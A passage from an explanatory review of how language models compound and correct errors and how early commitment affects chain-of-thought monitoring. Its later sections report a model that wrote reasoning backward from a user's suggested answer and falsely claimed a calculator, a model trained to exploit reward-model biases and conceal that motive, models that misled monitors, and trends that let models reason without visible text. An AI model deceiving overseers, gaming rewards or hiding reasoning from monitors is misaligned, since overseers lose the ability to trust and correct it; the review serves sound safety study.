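Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first assumption. They argue that only a few tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, can derail a text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the context grows. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

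P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 of these key tokens, each with a 1 per cent error rate, and the other tokens are always right, the whole answer is correct about 40 per cent of the time. If key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text as answers get longer, accuracy still declines exponentially, only more slowly. The argument therefore holds only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the answer, n. They assume this, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the error rates for both kinds of token together on one benchmark.

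### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real models can also do worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

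The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying over an old error didn't lower the score. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were just as susceptible to these errors. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

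*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this feedback as a recurrence. The failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the failure rate with an error-free history and c measures how much earlier errors add to later failure rates. With q = 0.1 per cent and c = 0.01, the rate rises to 0.27 per cent by step 100. These values are illustrative, and the paper does not fit the formula to data.

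Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning model built on V3, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one test, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the matching test, the user only asked the question, and Tsui began the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. The other tests used errors in school mathematics and in harder problems.

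Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The self-correction blind spot rate would be zero if models corrected errors in their own replies as well as they corrected the same errors in a user's message, and 100 per cent if they never corrected their own. It averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 per cent. In its non-reasoning mode, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.8 per cent after "Wait" was added and 84.3 per cent in its reasoning mode. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

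Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because people who write example answers for chat models usually write polished ones. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, which shrank its blind spot by 76 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, but the model also got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned to check its work in general.

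Whether an error appears in the model's reply or the user's message also independently affects whether the model corrects it. Tsui averaged the difference between hidden states for errors in the two places, then subtracted this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then corrected more errors, though strong steering sometimes backfired. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

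A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that after "The answer is 3", the model has answered the question and can end its turn, whereas a user's message always requires a reply. Adding "Wait" makes stopping there unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. "Wait" also followed answers known to be wrong. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether an answer is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues found that lowering a model's confidence made it abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

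The blind spot also explains only a small share of the mistakes that models make unprompted. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's errors. The models caught 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The rest may reflect gaps in knowledge, which a reminder to check would not fix.

### A mathematical account that doesn't hold up

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way a disturbance in the hidden states grows or shrinks. They write J_t for the matrix that describes how a small change in the hidden state at step t − 1 changes the one at step t, and multiply these matrices together:

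F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If F acts repeatedly on a disturbance, the disturbance dies out when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow when ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu's condition is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. They add that a word such as "Wait" activates self-correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

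where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word changes the hidden state.

These two conditions conflict. The threshold is 0.33 at ρ = 0.5, where the theory predicts no blind spot, but it falls to zero at ρ = 1 and −0.2 at ρ = 1.5. So wherever the blind spot exists, any word that changes the hidden state at all should remove it. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be below the threshold, and then reverses it in words. Nor does it establish that a disturbance becomes harder to detect as it grows, when detection might just as well become easier. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2 per cent, but a good fit doesn't resolve the contradiction in the theory. The training-data account has better support, because Tsui changed the data and the blind spot shrank.

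### Planting errors in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on average in Tsui's tests, so they should also recover from errors planted in the middle of their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that they usually do in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. The researchers took correct solutions from nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and cut each solution off at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length. They then altered the last remaining step or paraphrased all the remaining text, and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

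Most models recovered almost perfectly on mathematics, science and logic. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models still recovered more than 99 per cent of the time after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between the steps. In another test, the researchers had a different model continue the reasoning after the alteration. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, recovered 97 per cent of the time when it continued the smallest model's work. The smallest model recovered only 67 per cent of the time when it continued QwQ's work, so recovery depended mostly on which model continued the reasoning.

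The models often had to write extra text to recover. For three of them, the table shows how much longer or shorter the reasoning became, not counting the inserted text.

| What the researchers inserted | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| A wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
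| The start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| A paraphrase of the reasoning so far | −37% | −62% | −44% |

A wrong step did much less harm than an irrelevant paragraph. One model outside the table, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so correcting errors doesn't account for all of the extra text.

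Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, although a manual check found that it preserved the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15 per cent of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 8 per cent after a paraphrase. After the other changes, doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt seems to help models recover, but the paraphrases may also have changed other aspects of style that matter.

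### Why other experiments find poor recovery

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much poorer recovery. They put unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The text was empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent of its original value.

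Larger models were better at identifying irrelevant text as unhelpful when asked, but not at recovering from it. When the researchers inserted the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest distilled R1 model (7 billion parameters) was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest (70 billion). Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers inspected 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, it had continued working on the unrelated problem. In 29, it had stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details of the wrong problem.

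The position of the inserted text explains part of the disagreement. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning at different points and found that four of the models it tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, recovered least often when the distraction came at the very start. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 recovered 65.5 per cent of the time from distractions at the start, and between 81.5 and 93.0 per cent of the time from later ones. When a model's reasoning opens with a different problem, only the prompt can direct it back to the original question. By a tenth of the way through, where von Recum and colleagues made their earliest changes, a model has often restated the question and begun to solve it.

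The amount of text matters too. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step, while Yang and colleagues inserted as much as a complete solution with its final answer. The problems also differed in difficulty, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each change. On logic problems, this raised the robustness score by an average of 20.5 percentage points when unrelated reasoning began a tenth of the way through. Scores cannot exceed 100, so the average without "Wait" was at most 79.5, well short of near-perfect. After a wrong step, "Wait" added less than one point because the models were already recovering without it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with wrong solutions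 and with complete solutions to altered questions, but accuracy on these still reached only about half its normal level.

Larger models thus recover better when they need to spot a wrong calculation, but can recover worse when they need to notice that the whole line of reasoning belongs to another question. Yang and colleagues observed that larger models are more likely to continue in line with the inserted text. Their skill at matching context, which helps them on other tasks, may hurt them here, but nobody has tested this directly.

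Larger models are clearly better at recovering from plain arithmetic errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems, with one equation altered.

| Model | Correct steps | One wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
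| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The models' replies refer to the partial solution as something they had been given, so this resembles the condition in which Tsui attributed the error to the user. Even there, small models often fail by carrying the wrong number forward.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still reached the right answer after failures that arose without any intervention. On some tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the chat models recovered more often. On two tests with images, the reasoning models did better because they made fewer mistakes in the first place.

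One small experiment leaves it unclear whether training models on solutions that begin with a mistake helps them recover from errors in mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on such solutions using reinforcement learning. The model then solved 24 of 100 problems when the solution it had to continue began with a mistake, compared with 19 after the same training without mistakes. With so few problems, a difference of five could easily be chance.

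### Output that can be erased or rewritten

All of these models have to work around a mistake that stays in their context, but the mistake can also be removed. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cut failed solutions back to the last valid step and had the model continue from there several times. In some cases a new attempt reached the right answer, so the original failure came from an unlucky continuation, but in others every new attempt failed.

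Rewinding needs something to decide when to rewind. Miranda's example is a proof checker such as Lean, which can reject a faulty step and have the model write another. Suppose that a model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, and a checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is then

(0.01 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001

The chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37 to 90 per cent. This assumes that a new attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first, which would not hold for the failures that persisted in every continuation.

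A reset token would let the model decide when to start over. Developers would train the model to write this token when it has started badly, and the software would then show the reader only the text after it. If the discarded text stays in the context, the model can learn from the failed attempt, but the errors in that attempt can also influence the new one. If the software deletes the text, the model starts afresh and may repeat the mistake. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) pursues a related idea, reinforcement learning with erasable reasoning, on the grounds that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself.

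Some text diffusion models can revise individual words, whereas a reset token would discard the good words along with the bad ones. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In the simplest version, a word stays fixed once the model has filled it in, as it would in an autoregressive model. Remasking removes this restriction by turning doubtful words back into blanks, which the model fills again using the words on both sides. In the breakfast sentence, it could change "a" to "an" after choosing "apple".

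Neither method helps with an error the model doesn't detect. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong number will neither write a reset token after the number nor turn it back into a blank. An outside checker can catch such errors, but only in work it can verify.

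## What early commitment means for overseers who read the reasoning

People who supervise AI systems read models' chains of thought, or have another model read them, to catch problems that the final output doesn't reveal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the problems this monitoring can detect. If a model settles on its answer early, its written reasoning may still reveal some of these problems but be a poor guide to others.

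### Why long computations have to pass through text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to write down its reasoning if a task is hard enough. If each step depends on the one before, a model with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layers' worth of steps in one forward pass, however long the prompt is. To continue, it has to write a token and start again from the bottom layer. A calculation that needs 600 layers' worth of dependent steps takes at least ten forward passes, with nine tokens written in between.

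Each token carries little information, at most log₂ 100,000 or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A long calculation therefore has to go through the text a little at a time, where an overseer can read it. Korbak and colleagues add that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, although further training could change that habit.

Even if the argument is correct, the text may not be understandable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer.

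It is also hard to say which tasks are long enough to require written reasoning. A task that takes a person many steps may take a network few. One of Huang, Nickell and colleagues' models searched 256 steps ahead without writing anything. In principle, a network could follow a chain of 256 links in eight rounds by working out where each pair of links leads, then combining the pairs into fours, and so on. But Xu and colleagues' models had to count in writing to solve parity problems, even though these allow a similar shortcut. A model's number of layers limits how much it can do without writing, but only tests on that model can show how much it actually does.

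Short inferences can fit inside one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active during this step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The text never mentions either state. A rhyme chosen at a line break also doesn't appear in the text until the model writes it, so an overseer can't count on seeing a plan this short.

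### A cosine worked out from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the written steps reversed the order of the computation. They gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5 and told it that the user had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to reach 4, but it had actually worked backward from the user's 4 to get 0.8.

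The features showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's message by the 5 it was about to multiply by. It had worked backward from the answer to the cosine, though its text presented the cosine as a step toward the answer. When the researchers suppressed any of the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

The cosine is actually about 0.755 in radians, so a reader who quickly checked whether that line was plausible would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. To reach 3, for example, it would need a cosine of 0.6.

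This resembles planning a rhyme, since a number later in the text determines an earlier one. That does no harm in a poem, but it misleads readers of a calculation, who take each step as a reason for the next.

Haiku's written steps matched its computation when the problem contained the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine. Its features showed that it computed the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way. In a third case, the problem contained the cosine but the user suggested no answer, and Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it did a calculation and think it was guessing, but their method could have missed a calculation.

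An overseer who knew that Haiku had no calculator could spot the false claim in the text. But they would have to change the user's answer or look inside the network to discover that the model had worked backwards from that answer.

These examples don't show how often models work backwards. Lindsey and colleagues call the case somewhat artificial, and they began with a clear guess about what they would find. Their method also can't explain why the model attended to the suggested answer.

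### Checking an answer, finding its cause and spotting intentions

Early commitment is least harmful when an overseer only wants to check an answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so a model that committed to a result in advance may still write a sound derivation. The overseer still has to check the steps independently, because the model's own checks may be nearly worthless.

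Suppose that a model's answers are right 70 per cent of the time, and that its written checks approve 98 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The probability that an approved answer is right is then

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72

The check has raised confidence by only two percentage points. If it approved 20 per cent of wrong answers, the probability that the answer is right would be 0.92. These numbers are invented, but checks written after the commitment boundary are probably closer to the first example, since they seldom change the answer.

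Early commitment matters more to an overseer who wants to know why a model gave an answer. Suppose a model settles on a supplier because a memo in its prompt favoured that company, then writes a careful comparison of prices. The comparison may be accurate, but changing the prices in it won't change the recommendation. Text written after the commitment can't have caused it, and earlier text may not have either.

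Overseers can test what causes an answer by changing the reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues did when they altered numbers, or by changing the prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed the suggested answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes three kinds of evaluation, one of which changes the prompt and tests whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Overseers need such tests even when a probe can predict the answer before any reasoning, because wrong reasoning may still change the answer, as in Cox and colleagues' anachronism task.

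Whether a model mentions an intention matters more than when it committed to it. If a model writes that it means to cheat on a test, the overseer has learned something important even if the model had already decided. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence, because a model may have to write out a complicated scheme but can decide to flatter the user or skip a tedious check without writing that down.

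A model may not need to work out a goal that is always present. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, which scores responses during training. One of these biases favoured poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

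A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the model beginning an extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model's goal therefore influenced its behaviour without any written reasoning about it.

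Reasoning with no sign of bad intentions is therefore reassuring only if the harm would take more computation than the model can do without writing it out. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends that developers measure how much a model can do this way before they rely on monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to the paper, a safety case based on monitoring would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

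### What makes models harder to monitor

Early results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reported that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind it, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully harmed monitorability.

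In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were also poor at controlling their chains of thought. This was encouraging, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning text on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined quickly with more post-training and with longer reasoning.

By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can reason without a chain of thought, and controllability, the ability measured in March. Models reasoned better this way when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could both increase controllability.

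The November study found that reinforcement learning can sometimes increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the March finding, but the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. Still, developers can no longer assume that more post-training will make it harder for a model to control its reasoning.

The finding about perplexity is more troublesome because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that as perplexity improves, models consistently get better at working without written reasoning. It calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their models, as OpenAI has done. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, which suggests one possible reason for the link. Models that predict text better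 may also do more of their preparation in hidden states.

The serial argument depends on architecture, because some models, such as Huginn, can repeat layers before writing a token. If the 60-layer model described earlier ran all its layers ten times before each token, it could finish the 600-step calculation without writing any of it down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) describes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says safety researchers also observed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice,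 developers file this report with the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI acknowledges that its two measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its reasoning text may not tend to hide anything. Both measures describe what a model could hide from an overseer, and OpenAI concludes from them that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, likewise conclude from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

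Developers may be able to reverse some of this with training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, it may be too hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. The paper's training method addresses the first problem by rewarding chains of thought that carry more information about the model's own output. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as a reward. Doing so could teach a model to write whatever satisfies the monitor.

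Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that this improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to mislead a monitor during earlier training. In models without this problem, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

A reward for information doesn't by itself solve the problem of early commitment. A model could earn it by stating an answer it had already chosen, since that text would predict the output perfectly without having caused it. Bakker and Anwar report that the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that their models did more than state a chosen answer. It is unclear whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

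### What probes can add

Probes can detect information that a model hasn't written, such as the early answers in Boppana and colleagues' experiments. Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run, so developers could apply one to every response.

A gap between what a probe finds and what the text shows is hard to interpret. Such gaps often appear on easy recall questions, so an overseer who treated every gap as a sign of deception would mostly investigate those. A gap is still a reason not to assume that the written deliberation caused the answer.

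Probes also make mistakes, and their false positives matter more when the behaviour they look for is rare. Suppose 100 responses in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful responses and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged responses will be harmful. A flag from this probe wouldn't be enough to justify blocking a response, but the probe could reduce the number of chains of thought that someone has to read from a million to about 10,000.

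An overseer's probe may have the same weaknesses that researchers have found in other probes. It may detect only the next word, or information that doesn't affect the output, and it may work less well on unfamiliar tasks. The overseer can test whether the information affects the output by changing the hidden states, but this requires running the model again.

Intentions are also hard to probe for, because researchers need labelled examples to train a probe. For a multiple-choice question, they can record which option the model finally chose. They have no comparable record of what a model intended, so they usually have to create examples by training a model to pursue a hidden goal or instructing it to deceive. A probe that works on these examples may miss an intention that arose in some other way. Searching features doesn't require labelled examples, but someone still has to recognise which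 features are important. When Lindsey and colleagues found the features for reward-model biases, they already knew what goal Marks and colleagues had given the model.
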